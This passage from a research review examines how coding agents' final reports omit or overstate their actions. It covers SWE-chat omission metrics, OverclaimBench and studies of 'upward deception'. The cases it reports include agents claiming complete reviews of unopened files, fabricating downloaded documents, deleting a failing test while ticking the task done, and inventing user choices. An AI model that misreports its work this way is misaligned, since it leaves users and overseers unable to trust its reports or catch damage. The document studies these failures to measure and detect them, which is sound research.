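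Models also make mistakes on familiar tests. In *UserHarness*, Qian, Liu and Ji (2026) gave models five older theory-of-mind tests, including two that use simple stories about objects being moved. GPT-5.4 averaged 72.6% across the five. When the researchers made it keep an explicit record of what each character had observed and believed, its average rose by 23 points. Such a record can help, but much of the gain came from rules the researchers wrote, such as updating a character's beliefs only when that character could observe the change.

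People who depend on an agent's reports need it to take into account what they know, even in situations it hasn't met before, whether or not it has a theory of mind in any deep sense. The evidence on this is discouraging for models up to early 2026, though less so for the strongest of them. Many of the failures shrink when someone tells the model to consider what the other person knows.

### What a user knows about the model's own actions

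None of these tests requires a model to judge what a human user knows about the model's own actions. The "user" in *UserHarness* is a character in a story, the teammates in *EnactToM* are other AI agents, and Liam exists only in a simulation. Such a test may exist elsewhere, but the best-known tests of theory of mind don't cover this judgement, which an agent has to make when it reports to its user.

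In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz had models track what two people believed as they worked together, which is closer to tracking what a real user believes. One person searched a building while the other gave directions over an audio link, using an incomplete map. Models read transcripts of six of these conversations and recorded each person's beliefs and goals after every remark. The researchers compared the models' records with records that people had made using video.

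In four of the six conversations, the beliefs and goals that the model o3-mini attributed to people without evidence outnumbered those it missed. An agent that made the same kind of error about its owner might assume the owner knows things they don't. But many of these errors may concern goals or the positions of boxes, and the model was following other people's work, not reporting its own.

Gu and colleagues' three questions would be easy to adapt to an agent's own actions. Right after an agent deletes the "customers 2019" table, researchers could make three copies of the agent. They could ask the first whether the owner knows the table is gone, ask the second whether the owner will look for 2019 orders in the new database, and have the third write the final report. If the agent wrongly thinks the owner knows, the first copy should answer incorrectly. If the first copy answers correctly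 and the report still omits the deletion, the agent either didn't use what it could work out about the owner or had some other reason to leave the deletion out.

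## What coding agents leave out of their final reports

Tests of theory of mind mostly use invented stories and simulated houses. Coding agents provide evidence from real work, because their software keeps a log that researchers can compare with the final report. Researchers can learn a good deal from these comparisons about how much agents leave out, but very little about why.

### Recordings of real sessions

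Most of this evidence comes from a public collection of coding agent sessions described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). The developers had installed Entire, a tool that records their messages, the agent's replies and every tool call. By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions from 707 software projects. The developers are early adopters who chose to make their recordings public, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project. If a developer throws away everything an agent produced, the recording never reaches the collection, so some of the worst failures are probably missing.

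Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the first release, which has 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for 82.9% of the sessions. For each session, they compared the agent's stated plan, the log and the agent's last message, which they treated as its final report.

### Two measures of a report

A language model first split each report into separate claims, such as "I updated the settings file". Simple rules then matched claims to actions in the log by file name or command, and a model judged the claims that the rules couldn't place, a little over half of the total. Each claim could match at most one action. Omission is the share of actions that no claim matched:

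**omission = 1 − (actions matched by at least one claim ÷ all actions in the log)**

Suppose the agent takes eight actions to move the mail-order firm's database. It might write either of two reports. Report A reads, "I copied the tables and updated the settings file. The new server responds." Report B reads, "I deleted customers 2019 as a duplicate and copied the other tables. The new server responds."

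| Action in the log | Type | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the list of tables | Read | | |
| Read the settings file | Read | | |
| Read a sample of "customers 2019" | Read | | |
| Delete "customers 2019" | Execute | | Mentioned |
| Copy the other tables | Execute | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Change the settings file | Write | Mentioned | |
| Restart the new server | Execute | | |
| Check that the new server responds | Execute | Mentioned | Mentioned |

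Each report includes three of the eight actions, so both have an omission rate of 1 − 3/8, or 0.625. But the owner would learn that a table is gone only from Report B.

The second measure, recoverability, tests how much of the log a reader could reconstruct. A model reads only the report and lists the types of action it implies, using six types such as read, write and execute. Its score combines precision (P), the share of listed actions that the log also contains, with recall (R), the share of logged actions that the list covers:

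**recoverability = 2PR ÷ (P + R)**

The model should list one write and two executes from Report A. All three are in the log, so P is 1, R is 3/8 and recoverability is 0.55. Report B implies three executes and also scores 0.55. Neither measure distinguishes the report that discloses the deletion from the one that doesn't.

### What the reports contained

Average omission was 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions with both a usable report and a log, so reports mentioned 9.4% of the actions on average. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Since each claim can match only one action, a report with four claims about 59 actions can't score below 1 − 4/59, or 0.93. Average omission was therefore high mostly because the reports were short.

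Recoverability averaged 0.20 and has a similar limit. A reader who correctly lists four actions from a log of 59 scores only 0.13, close to the study's median of 0.14. Longer reports would improve both scores, but few developers would want them.

The method also counts some reported actions as omitted. For example, it treats "I updated twelve files" as one claim, which covers only one action. A more serious problem is that the log covers the whole session, which usually contains several requests, while the report is only the last message. If an agent deletes a table in response to the second request and says so then, it doesn't need to repeat this when it answers the fifth, because the user already knows. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the number of turns in a session didn't predict omission once they had accounted for the numbers of actions and claims, so this problem may not affect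 the average much. It could still determine whether a particular deletion is counted as omitted.

They write in the abstract that omission didn't depend on whether the session later needed human correction, but their results show a small difference. Omission was 1.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 0.6 to 2.5) in sessions where the developer later changed or removed lines the agent had written. In a session of 59 actions, that is about one more action left out. The difference probably isn't due to chance, but it is too small to make omission a useful warning sign.

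### Why the share omitted says little about harm

Most of these omissions are part of summarizing competently. In the later release of SWE-chat, reading files and searching text made up more than a fifth of all tool calls, and developers rarely need to hear about either. An agent can reasonably leave out 55 routine actions, but if it doesn't report a single deletion, the owner could lose years of orders.

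Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich searched the log for patterns that indicate irreversible commands, such as forced pushes (which can overwrite a project's shared history), hard resets (which discard unsaved changes) and commands that delete whole folders. They found 1,148 of these commands, or 0.3% of all actions, but didn't measure how often the reports mentioned them. If agents had reported all 1,148 and nothing else, they would have left out 99.7% of their actions and scored worse than agents that reported a tenth of their routine work and no irreversible commands.

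Checking 1,148 commands by hand would be tedious but feasible. Researchers would have to check whether the developer had asked for each command, since an agent that deletes a folder on request has little to disclose, and whether any message in the session mentioned it. They would also need a longer list of patterns, because deleting a database table isn't among the examples Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem in their reservation test by choosing one important fact in advance and checking whether the agent disclosed it.

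Even a complete count of unreported deletions wouldn't reveal what the agents believed, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say that their data don't show intent.

### A check that failed

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how often reports contained claims that the log didn't support. They used a model to judge the claims, and tested it by having a human coder judge 99 of the same claims without seeing the model's verdicts. The two agreed on 55. Given how often each accepted a claim, they would have agreed on about 45 by chance. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved, here 10 out of 54, or 0.185. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1, and 0.185 is too low for the model's verdicts to be usable.

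Most of the model's errors favoured the agent. It accepted 37 claims that the human coder rejected, and rejected only 7 that the coder accepted. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35.3% of claims were unsupported.

They keep the omission figure because a lenient judge credits reports with mentioning too many actions, which makes omission look lower than it is. That is reasonable but incomplete, since the limit of one action per claim makes omission look higher. The result is safe mainly because it hardly depends on the judge. A typical report with four claims would score between 0.93 and 1 whatever the judge decided, and recoverability doesn't use the judge.

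In one of the rejected claims, an agent reported "All tests pass" after a session in which it had searched through test files but never run a test. In another, the agent said it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no push. These are overclaims, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that the agent may well have believed it had reached the state it described.

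### Reports that follow the plan

An agent could also leave out an unexpected action because it writes its report from its plan. Suppose it planned to copy the tables, test the server and update the documentation, but along the way it also deleted "customers 2019". A report that follows the plan step by step will omit the deletion, even if the agent never considers what the owner knows.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether reports follow the plan more closely than the work, using 2,327 sessions that had a plan, a log and a report. They turned each plan, log and report into a sequence of action types, then measured how much of the report's sequence matched the plan and subtracted how much of it matched the log. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan. The median score was zero, so reports did not favour the plan in general. But scores rose as the work departed from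 the plan, with a correlation of 0.55, and where the two differed most, reports typically resembled the plan more than the log. The model that extracted the plans had passed a manual check, unlike the one that judged the claims.

Some of this correlation follows from how the result is calculated. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, the log contains every planned step, so the report must fit the log at least as well as it fits the plan. The result then can't be above zero, whatever the agent writes. The more planned steps the agent skips, the higher the result can go. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich adjusted for the lengths of the three sequences and the effect barely changed, but that adjustment doesn't remove the constraint. Agents may well write reports from their plans, but the correlation is weaker evidence of this than it appears.

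### Whether the missing information matters

The study by Xu and colleagues better shows how much the omitted information matters. A reader answered questions about coding tasks, using either the agent's full working context or every report the agent had written so far, not just the last one. Two language models labelled a sample of the questions by whether a supervisor would need the answer. On questions that both labelled relevant, the reader scored 55.3% with the reports and 91.4% with the full context. This 36-point gap is nearly as large as the gap for all questions, so the agents weren't just leaving out trivia.

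In one task, an agent was modifying Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. It worked out that its change could crash some sites when a person changed their password and then visited from another device. Its reports didn't explain when this would happen, even though its last instruction was to assess the remaining risks. Someone who asks about remaining risks presumably doesn't know them, so the agent is unlikely to have left this out because it assumed the user knew. Perhaps it thought the case was too rare to matter.

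Another omission is easier to defend because nothing was lost. An agent undid its own changes to run a comparison, the comparison crashed before any tests had run, and the agent restored the changes from a backup. Its reports gave only the eventual results. Some supervisors would still want to know about this.

The reports more often mentioned information without enough detail than left it out entirely. Two people examined a sample of the information that readers couldn't recover, and estimated that the reports had mentioned 55% to 59% of it too briefly and had not mentioned 34% to 42% at all. One report, for example, referred to a test with a fake program but didn't name the two scripts involved or explain what each did. This resembles the illusion of transparency. When Xu and colleagues added bare mentions of such facts to the reports, readers' scores didn't improve, but adding the supporting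 evidence raised them by 19 points.

Lack of space explains only part of the loss. When a model with access to the full context rewrote the reports at about the same total length, readers' scores rose from 67% to 75%.

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer serious mismatches in pull requests, which are sets of code changes proposed for others to review. Of 23,247 pull requests by five agents, 1.7% had descriptions that badly mismatched the code. The researchers then classified 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. The most common problem was claiming changes that the agent hadn't made (45.4%), while 22.0% left out significant changes.

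The 1.7% is probably too low, because the automatic score behind it caught only 55% of the misaligned descriptions in a sample that people had checked. But an agent also has less to leave out of a pull request description, which has to cover the finished changes, not every step along the way. Reviewers can see the changed code next to the description, though the code wouldn't show them that an agent had deleted a table from a live database.

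### False claims are easier to check

Researchers can check the claims in a report against the log. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, did this by hand for 435 reports from SWE-chat. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%), and two or more in 100 of those. They warn against treating this as the rate for the whole collection, since some claims were impossible to settle and recoverable logs are skewed towards well-documented work. The rate also depends heavily on the definition used. Baumann and colleagues cite a study by the research group Transluce that found agents overselling their success in only 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions.

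Yang and colleagues separately collected cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent then admitted the problem. They sorted 339 such claims by what went wrong, using four categories with eleven subtypes. Some claims belong to more than one category.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after 225 tests passed, but had sent its changes to the wrong copy of the project |
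| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent said that a tool prints no closing message in a trial run, but the user had a trial run that contained one |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a new version as "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested the old one |

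In many of these cases the agent had done real work but claimed more than it had established. It often seems to have been wrong about the work itself. An agent can't report that its changes went to the wrong place if it doesn't realise they did. This differs from cases where the agent knows a fact and leaves it out because it assumes the user already knows it.

Correcting false claims takes time. After challenging one, users sent an average of 4.29 messages before the matter was settled. Agents spent a mean of 12.71 minutes (median 5.57) responding and running tools. These times exclude the wait for each user message, so they miss much of the time people spent reading and checking. Yang and colleagues labelled 40.28% of users' messages in these cases as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% of randomly chosen messages from other sessions. The false reports don't explain all of that dissatisfaction,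 because the software was often still broken too.

They also built a checker called FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to break a report into claims and compare each with the log. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. Without this procedure, the same model caught only 60% when asked to find unfaithful claims.

FaithDetector can't find what a report omits, because it starts from the report's claims. If the owner's agent writes "All tables are on the new server," the checker can find the deletion in the log and flag the claim. Report A would pass because its three claims are true. An agent trained to satisfy such a checker could learn to say less. Yang and colleagues write that rewarding only the absence of false claims "favors omission". In one of their cases, an agent listed seven places where it said it had added a help label,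 and one was wrong. Deleting the whole claim would remove the error, but also the six correct items.

### Omissions that nobody notices

Developers' complaints provide another way to find bad reports. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. A language model found 16,118 such moments, and people who checked a sample of 200 judged 93% to be genuine. About a quarter of the sessions come from SWE-chat, so this study partly overlaps with the other two.

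Agents reported their own work inaccurately in 22.58% of the episodes. In one, a developer asked an agent to confirm that a task was completely finished. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place, and the developer immediately ran into a database error. The share of episodes with inaccurate reports grew between February 2025 and April 2026. But the number of episodes per user message fell over the same period, so inaccurate reports may not have become more common overall.

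In 90.50% of episodes, the only damage was wasted effort or lost trust, while 11 episodes caused harm that was hard to reverse. In one of those 11, an agent trying to set up passwordless login replaced a service's store of user accounts, and the developer said that this had destroyed existing users' data. Tang and colleagues report that 91.49% of the problems with a visible resolution were fixed only after the developer objected. That figure is high partly because the study counted a problem as an episode only if the developer had objected or corrected the agent.

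This design also excludes the most important omissions, which are the ones the user never discovers. The owner of the mail-order firm can't object to a deletion they haven't heard about, so the session would appear to have gone well. The 11 episodes therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents do lasting damage without reporting it. The definition of inaccurate reporting covers false claims of success, claims about actions the agent never took and exaggerated coverage, but not failing to mention an action it did take.

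Tang and colleagues also tried to identify causes. For inaccurate reports, 48.17% of the cause labels they assigned were "cannot determine". The other labels include unclear instructions, lost context and acting too soon, but none covers an agent that wrongly assumes the developer already knows something.

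## Telling a mistaken assumption from concealment

Tang and colleagues often couldn't determine why an agent had reported its work inaccurately. Researchers who set the task themselves can judge this better, because they know what they asked the agent to report and which facts it had. Their results make it unlikely that a mistaken assumption about the user explains the most misleading reports, but they don't establish that agents mean to hide anything.

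### Reviews of unopened files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on five reviewing jobs, together called OverclaimBench. The jobs include checking 240 mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service and deciding whether payments software is ready for release. The researchers planted one to four defects in each set of files. Every set was small enough for each of the eight commercial models to take in at once, so those agents could have read everything.

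The researchers ran 12 models, usually 20 times on each job, for 1,140 runs in total. They counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's context. Even by this lenient standard, agents left files unopened in 67.9% of runs. A judge model then compared the reports from these incomplete runs with a list of the unopened files. The agent admitted the gap in 19.6% of the reports, didn't mention it in 27.5%, and falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8%. Smyth and colleagues classify the last two groups, 80.4% of the reports, as misleading.

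The models differed a good deal, as these six show. The last three columns are shares of the incomplete runs.

| Model | Runs with unopened files | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
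| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 4% | 40% | 56% |

An agent that assumes the user knows which files it opened might not mention that it left some unread, but it has no reason to say it read them all. This assumption could therefore explain at most the 213 runs in which the agent didn't mention the unread files, about a third of the misleading runs.

A mistaken assumption is a poor explanation even for those cases, because the prompts asked agents to report how they had scoped their reviews. A user who asks this presumably doesn't know. An agent might reasonably take "scope" to mean the topics it covered, but some agents gave answers that left the wrong impression. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it had "cross-checked" the 240 proof files against the minutes of a seminar, but it had never opened 219 of the files. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments software,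 which was true, but it had not opened 85 of them.

Smyth and colleagues found that agents claimed a complete review about as often in runs where they covered less than a tenth of the material as in runs where they covered nearly all of it. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. An agent that has listed the file names and read a log discussing many of the proofs might lose track of which ones it opened. But if that explained the false claims, they would mostly occur in runs where the agent missed only a few files.

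Honest mistakes are more plausible when an agent delegates. In a separate experiment, the researchers required six models to use subagents, which are agents that a main agent starts to do part of its task. The average share of files opened rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading also rose, from 80.7% to 93.8%. A main agent that hasn't watched its subagents work may sincerely believe that they read everything.

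Some agents admitted that their reviews were incomplete. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that 113 unread proofs were "the main gap in what I'm telling you." Such warnings matter because incomplete reviews miss more defects. Agents that opened every file missed 32.4% of the planted defects, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

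Smyth and colleagues didn't test whether the models knew their reports were misleading. They identified overclaims by comparing the report with the log, regardless of intent. They also chose not to question the agents afterwards, to help keep them from realising they were in a test. So the results can't show whether Gemini used "cross-checked" to avoid saying "read". The rates also shouldn't be applied to everyday work, because the researchers made the jobs demanding after finding simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

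### Broken tools and missing files

An earlier study, *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found similar behaviour in older models that faced tasks they couldn't complete as instructed. It tested 11 models on 200 tasks built around ordinary obstacles, such as a broken tool or a missing file. The instructions did not encourage the agents to lie.

When the file-reading tool was broken, GPT-4.1 answered without reporting the problem in 27.5% of cases, the lowest rate of any model tested. Kimi K2 did so in 97.5%. In another type of task, the agent couldn't open the requested file, but a readable file with a similar name was in the same folder. GLM-4.5 used the substitute without saying so in 90% of cases. Some agents that couldn't download a document made up its contents and saved them as a file.

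Guo and colleagues call this "agentic upward deception", by analogy with employees who hide failures from their bosses. Their definition uses a function Φ that equals 1 if a task looks successful and 0 if it looks like a failure. One can judge this from the final report R or from the log τ (here τ has nothing to do with STEAM's probability). Given the user's goal g, deception occurs when

**Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)**

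Under this definition of deception, the task looks successful from the report but not from the log. The definition doesn't mention what the agent believed or wanted, so an agent that sincerely thought it had succeeded would also count as deceptive. Guo and colleagues frame deception "not as a maliciously learned policy" but as behaviour that exploits how little the user can see.

An agent might not repeat an error message because it assumes the user saw it too, but that assumption doesn't explain the made-up files. If the agent thought the user already knew that the download had failed, faking the download would be pointless. The researchers also counted an agent as honest if the invented file contained any hint that it wasn't real.

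An omission may also come from the required answer format, rather than from a mistaken assumption or concealment. Some tasks required a fixed format, such as multiple choice, and Guo and colleagues found that strict formats made the behaviour much more common. An agent that has to reply with a single letter may have nowhere to mention a broken tool.

### What each explanation predicts

Agents might also leave out failures because training rewarded reports that looked successful. An agent can have this habit without any belief about what the user knows or any plan to hide the failures. The table compares this habit with a mistaken assumption and with concealment.

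| Evidence | The agent wrongly assumes the user knows | Training rewarded successful-looking reports | The agent is concealing the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | Mentions that the user has seen the fact | May note the fact without mentioning the user | May give a reason to keep the fact from the user |
| Answer to a direct question | Candid | Probably candid, unless training also rewarded denials | Evasive or false |
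| Report after a notice that the user saw nothing | Now includes the fact | Changes little | Changes little, or says less |
| Report after a notice that the user saw everything | Still omits the fact | Hard to predict | Now includes the fact, because hiding it is pointless |
| Kind of fact omitted | Good and bad news alike | Mostly bad news | Mostly bad news |

An agent that never considers its reader, or that thinks a fact is trivial, should also leave out good and bad news alike.

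Testing both notices would be especially informative, because an agent with a mistaken assumption should disclose the fact after only one of them, while an agent concealing it should disclose it after only the other. The experiment needs only three copies of an agent, made as it begins its report. Two copies each get a different notice, and the third gets none. OverclaimBench would suit this experiment well because the researchers already know which files each agent skipped.

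Jiang and colleagues tried a notice that had little effect, but they were mainly dealing with unexplained labels, not unreported failures. Guo and colleagues found that changing the prompt reduced deceptive behaviour only slightly.

### Evidence from reasoning text

Many models write out their reasoning before they act or reply, so if an agent left something out because it thought the user already knew, that assumption might appear in its reasoning. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), the research group Transluce examined 8,600 coding sessions, some from SWE-chat and some from its own staff's use of agents.

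In one session, the agent had to update a set of tests and deleted one it couldn't get to pass. Its reasoning just before the report includes the words "There's one test that I removed", followed by a remark that most of the core functionality was intact. The agent then decided to write a brief summary, which has a tick next to "Integration Tests Converted" and gives the number of converted tests in the file, but doesn't mention the deleted one.

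This agent clearly hadn't forgotten the deletion. Its reasoning doesn't mention anything the user had seen or been told, so it isn't evidence that the agent assumed the user knew. The remark about core functionality suggests that the agent thought the deletion was minor. But the failing test may have meant that something in the software was broken, and a tick next to the whole task gives the user no reason to look. The reasoning is consistent with both a sincere judgment that the deletion didn't matter and a habit of making work look successful.

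Transluce found some overselling in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions, including severe overselling in 1.8%, the figure that Baumann and colleagues cite. In the staff sessions, the rates were 5.7% and 0.1%. The 1.8% is not the rate of knowing deception, because a case could count as severe either because the agent made a claim that its reasoning had recorded as false or because of the consequences, such as untested code going live.

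The study probably missed many omissions. Transluce reports that "lying by omission" was harder to catch than active misbehaviour, because the judge model had to check the entire session for something the agent should have done or said.

Reasoning text can also be wrong. In another of Transluce's cases, an agent was supposed to interview a user about product decisions and record the answers. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned an empty answer all sixteen times. Each time, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had made a choice, such as "The user selected 'Keep both versions'". It recorded these choices in a file for other agents to rely on. When the baffled user asked where the answers had come from, the agent replied that it had effectively been making up the decisions itself.

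The agent's reasoning appears to show that it sincerely but wrongly thought the user had made these choices. Its later confession suggests that it invented them. Neither text is enough to establish what happened, because each may not accurately describe how the choices came about. Still, this case is unusually close to the mistake discussed here, since the agent treated something the user had never heard of as already agreed.

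Reasoning that shows no intent to deceive is also weak evidence that an agent made an honest mistake. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes the AI Village, an experiment in which 16 models have each worked for dozens to hundreds of hours. The organisers found many self-serving falsehoods, but no case in which an agent stated in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then lied. They decline to call the falsehoods lies because they can't tell what the agents intended.

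*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* reports a similar gap in simple games. Nine models announced what they would do before choosing an action, and they broke their promises in about 56.6% of scenarios. For most of the models, a judge found no sign in the reasoning that the model recognised it was breaking a promise. An agent could likewise write a misleading report without reasoning about the user, and it would then look the same as an agent that had innocently failed to consider them.

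### What agents admit when asked

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes an agent that had to set up new computers using an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent reported that the task was done. Greenblatt noticed the problem while using the machines, and when he asked about it, the agent turned out to be well aware that the script had failed.

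That candour is evidence against concealment, or at least against determined concealment. It is compatible with the agent having assumed that Greenblatt saw the errors, but the agent's report isn't, because an agent that thought its user had watched the script fail would hardly have said that the task was done.

Greenblatt reports the same pattern in other work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Agents that had skipped part of a task usually admitted it as soon as Greenblatt asked whether they had followed all the instructions. One agent had to combine several approaches to a problem and describe how they differed. It didn't clearly point out that one approach was cheating, but said so immediately when asked. Greenblatt finds these quick admissions partly reassuring, because the agents didn't lie, and partly worrying, because they suggest the agents may have known at some level that the work was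 incomplete.

An admission is weaker evidence that an agent already knew about a problem if the agent has to investigate first. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an agent changed a program to create missing database tables and reported that this would fix the user's errors. The errors came back. When the user objected, the agent re-examined the code and found that the program was discarding every instruction for creating a table because each one began with a comment. The agent had been wrong about its own work, whereas the agent with the setup script already had the error messages in its context. Researchers who question agents should therefore record whether an agent can answer at once or needs to run new checks.

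Yang and colleagues' collection can't show how often agents are candid, because it leaves out agents that stuck to a false claim.

Questions can also produce false admissions. Greenblatt found that a request to look for problems sometimes led an agent to assume there was one, and one agent kept asking where the problem was when none existed. An agent that says "No, I skipped a step" may partly be agreeing with what it thinks the question implies. Researchers could check for this by asking the same question of agents that finished the whole task.

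Asking an agent why it left something out is less useful. One of Greenblatt's Opus 4.5 agents stopped early and cited time constraints that didn't exist. When questioned, it agreed that it had been looking for an excuse to stop. Greenblatt gives this admission little weight because the model probably has no better access to its own motives than another AI reading the same log would.

### Training that rewards apparent success

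Greenblatt calls this behaviour "apparent-success-seeking" and thinks most of it comes from training. A grader scores an agent's work, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the work is hard to check, the grader may have to rely partly on the agent's description of it. A report that admits to skipping a step could then score lower than one that doesn't mention it, even though the work is identical. Over many such tasks, the agent would learn not to mention skipped steps.

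On this account, the agent omits bad news because earlier graders didn't discover it, and it needn't consider what the present user knows. Greenblatt suspects that the behaviour comes from a jumble of learned habits and motivated reasoning, and doubts that the agents are pursuing a coherent hidden goal. Greenblatt also hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie directly and with clear intent.

The account's main advantage is that it explains which facts go missing. Greenblatt's agents mostly skipped the harder parts of a task, where they were more likely to fail and the result was hard to check. They almost never said they might have done something badly. An agent that merely overestimated what the user knew would have no reason to favour itself like this, and would be just as likely to leave out a success that had appeared on the screen.

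But users are much more likely to notice missing bad news. If an agent doesn't mention that a script failed, the user finds out when the machines don't work, but they may never know or care that it left out a check that passed. Greenblatt's evidence also comes from one person's experience, mainly with two models working alone for long periods on unusually difficult tasks. A fairer test would count how often agents report each of two similarly important facts from the same output, such as one backup that succeeded and another that failed.

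Smyth and colleagues also think training is the likely cause, but they suggest two ways it could happen. The first is the one Greenblatt describes, in which graders reward convincing reports of unfinished work. In the second, graders never reward a false report, because the training tasks are easy enough that agents always do the work they report. Training then never distinguishes an agent that aims to finish from one that aims to say it has finished, and the difference appears only when a later task is long or tedious. Smyth and colleagues didn't test either idea.

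### What AI companies report

OpenAI has given the clearest statement of a cause. According to Smyth and colleagues, it attributed the o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI could inspect its own training, but its explanation concerns claims about actions the model never took, not failures to report actions it did take.

OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. The models may have learned to admit that a task is impossible, but not that they skipped part of a possible one. Or other parts of training may still reward the appearance of success.

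Newer figures from OpenAI are hard to apply to unreported actions. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. These flags cover misaligned behaviour in general, so agents could be taking fewer forbidden actions without being more open about those they do take.

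Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". This supports the innocent explanation for some false reports after delegation, since the main agent may be repeating what a subagent told it.

A model that rarely writes dishonest summaries of code can also give a misleading account of a long job. Digital Applied (2026), a technology company's blog, reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest code summaries, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. On OverclaimBench, Fable 5 misled the user in 40 of 100 runs. The two tests measure different things, and long reviews give an agent far more to skip.

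Researchers can also look for signs of concealment inside a model, so they don't have to rely on what the agent writes. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes episodes in which internal features associated with concealment were active. Features are patterns of activity that researchers have linked to particular concepts. Anthropic explains the behaviour as an attempt to solve the user's task by unwanted means. An agent could therefore hide a shortcut from its user even if its only aim is to finish the task.

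## Instructions that tell coding agents what the user can see

Developers can't look up what a coding agent assumes about its user, but they can tell the agent what the user sees. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this in their coding agents' instructions. Several of these instructions correct the assumption that the user has already seen something. They show that developers expected this mistake or had come across it, but not how often agents make it.

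### Command output, plans and files

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* is a guide for developers who build on one of the models behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its sample prompt includes the line "The user does not command execution outputs," which is missing a verb. The same line appears with the word "see" in Diffchecker's *Old prompt (left), new prompt (right)*, a third party's comparison of two other Codex prompts. OpenAI evidently meant that the user doesn't see what a command prints.

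Under the prompt, the agent should therefore relay the important details or summarize the key lines when the user asks for the output of a command. Without this instruction, an agent might run the command, find the result in its own context and reply "There it is", as if the user could see it too.

Read strictly, the instruction to relay details covers only output the user has asked for. The owner of the mail-order firm never asked what the server returned when the agent deleted "customers 2019". The agent could still infer from the general statement that the owner hasn't seen the server's confirmation, and so mention the deletion. But the models Gu and colleagues tested often knew what a character was unaware of and then failed to use that knowledge, so the general statement may not be enough.

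Codex also has an instruction against the opposite mistake. Its planning tool displays the agent's planned steps on the user's screen. Tech Dev Notes' *gpt_5_1_prompt.md*, a third party's copy of a prompt from OpenAI's open-source Codex software, includes an instruction not to repeat the whole plan after updating it, because "the harness already displays it". (The harness is the software around the model.) An agent that repeats the plan underestimates what the user knows and wastes their time. The same agent could easily make both mistakes, because the plan and the command output are both text in its context, but the user can see only the plan.

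The GPT-5.3-Codex prompt also forbids telling the user to save or copy a file, since the user is on the same machine. The GPT-5.1 prompt explains that the user "has access to your work" and so doesn't need to see the contents of files the agent has written. That is a sensible reason not to paste a thousand lines of code into a reply, but a user with access to a file may not know that it has changed. Both prompts deal with this by having the agent give the file's path, which doesn't help with a deleted table because there is no file to open.

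### Updates that the user may have missed

An agent may also assume that the user knows something because the agent mentioned it in an earlier progress update. In *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide to its newest models, OpenAI warns that after a long task, the final answer may contain shorthand that the model used in its own reasoning or picked up from other agents. OpenAI suggests adding the instruction "Treat your final answer as the user's first look at your work", explaining that the software collapses earlier updates when it shows the final answer.

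Suppose the agent writes "customers 2019 is a duplicate, removing it" halfway through the migration. The owner might read this or might be away. In an ordinary conversation, telling the owner once would be enough. But here the agent has no evidence that anyone took the fact in, so by Clark and Brennan's standard it has only presented it. An agent that follows OpenAI's instruction writes as though the owner had read nothing, so it doesn't have to guess whether the owner saw the message.

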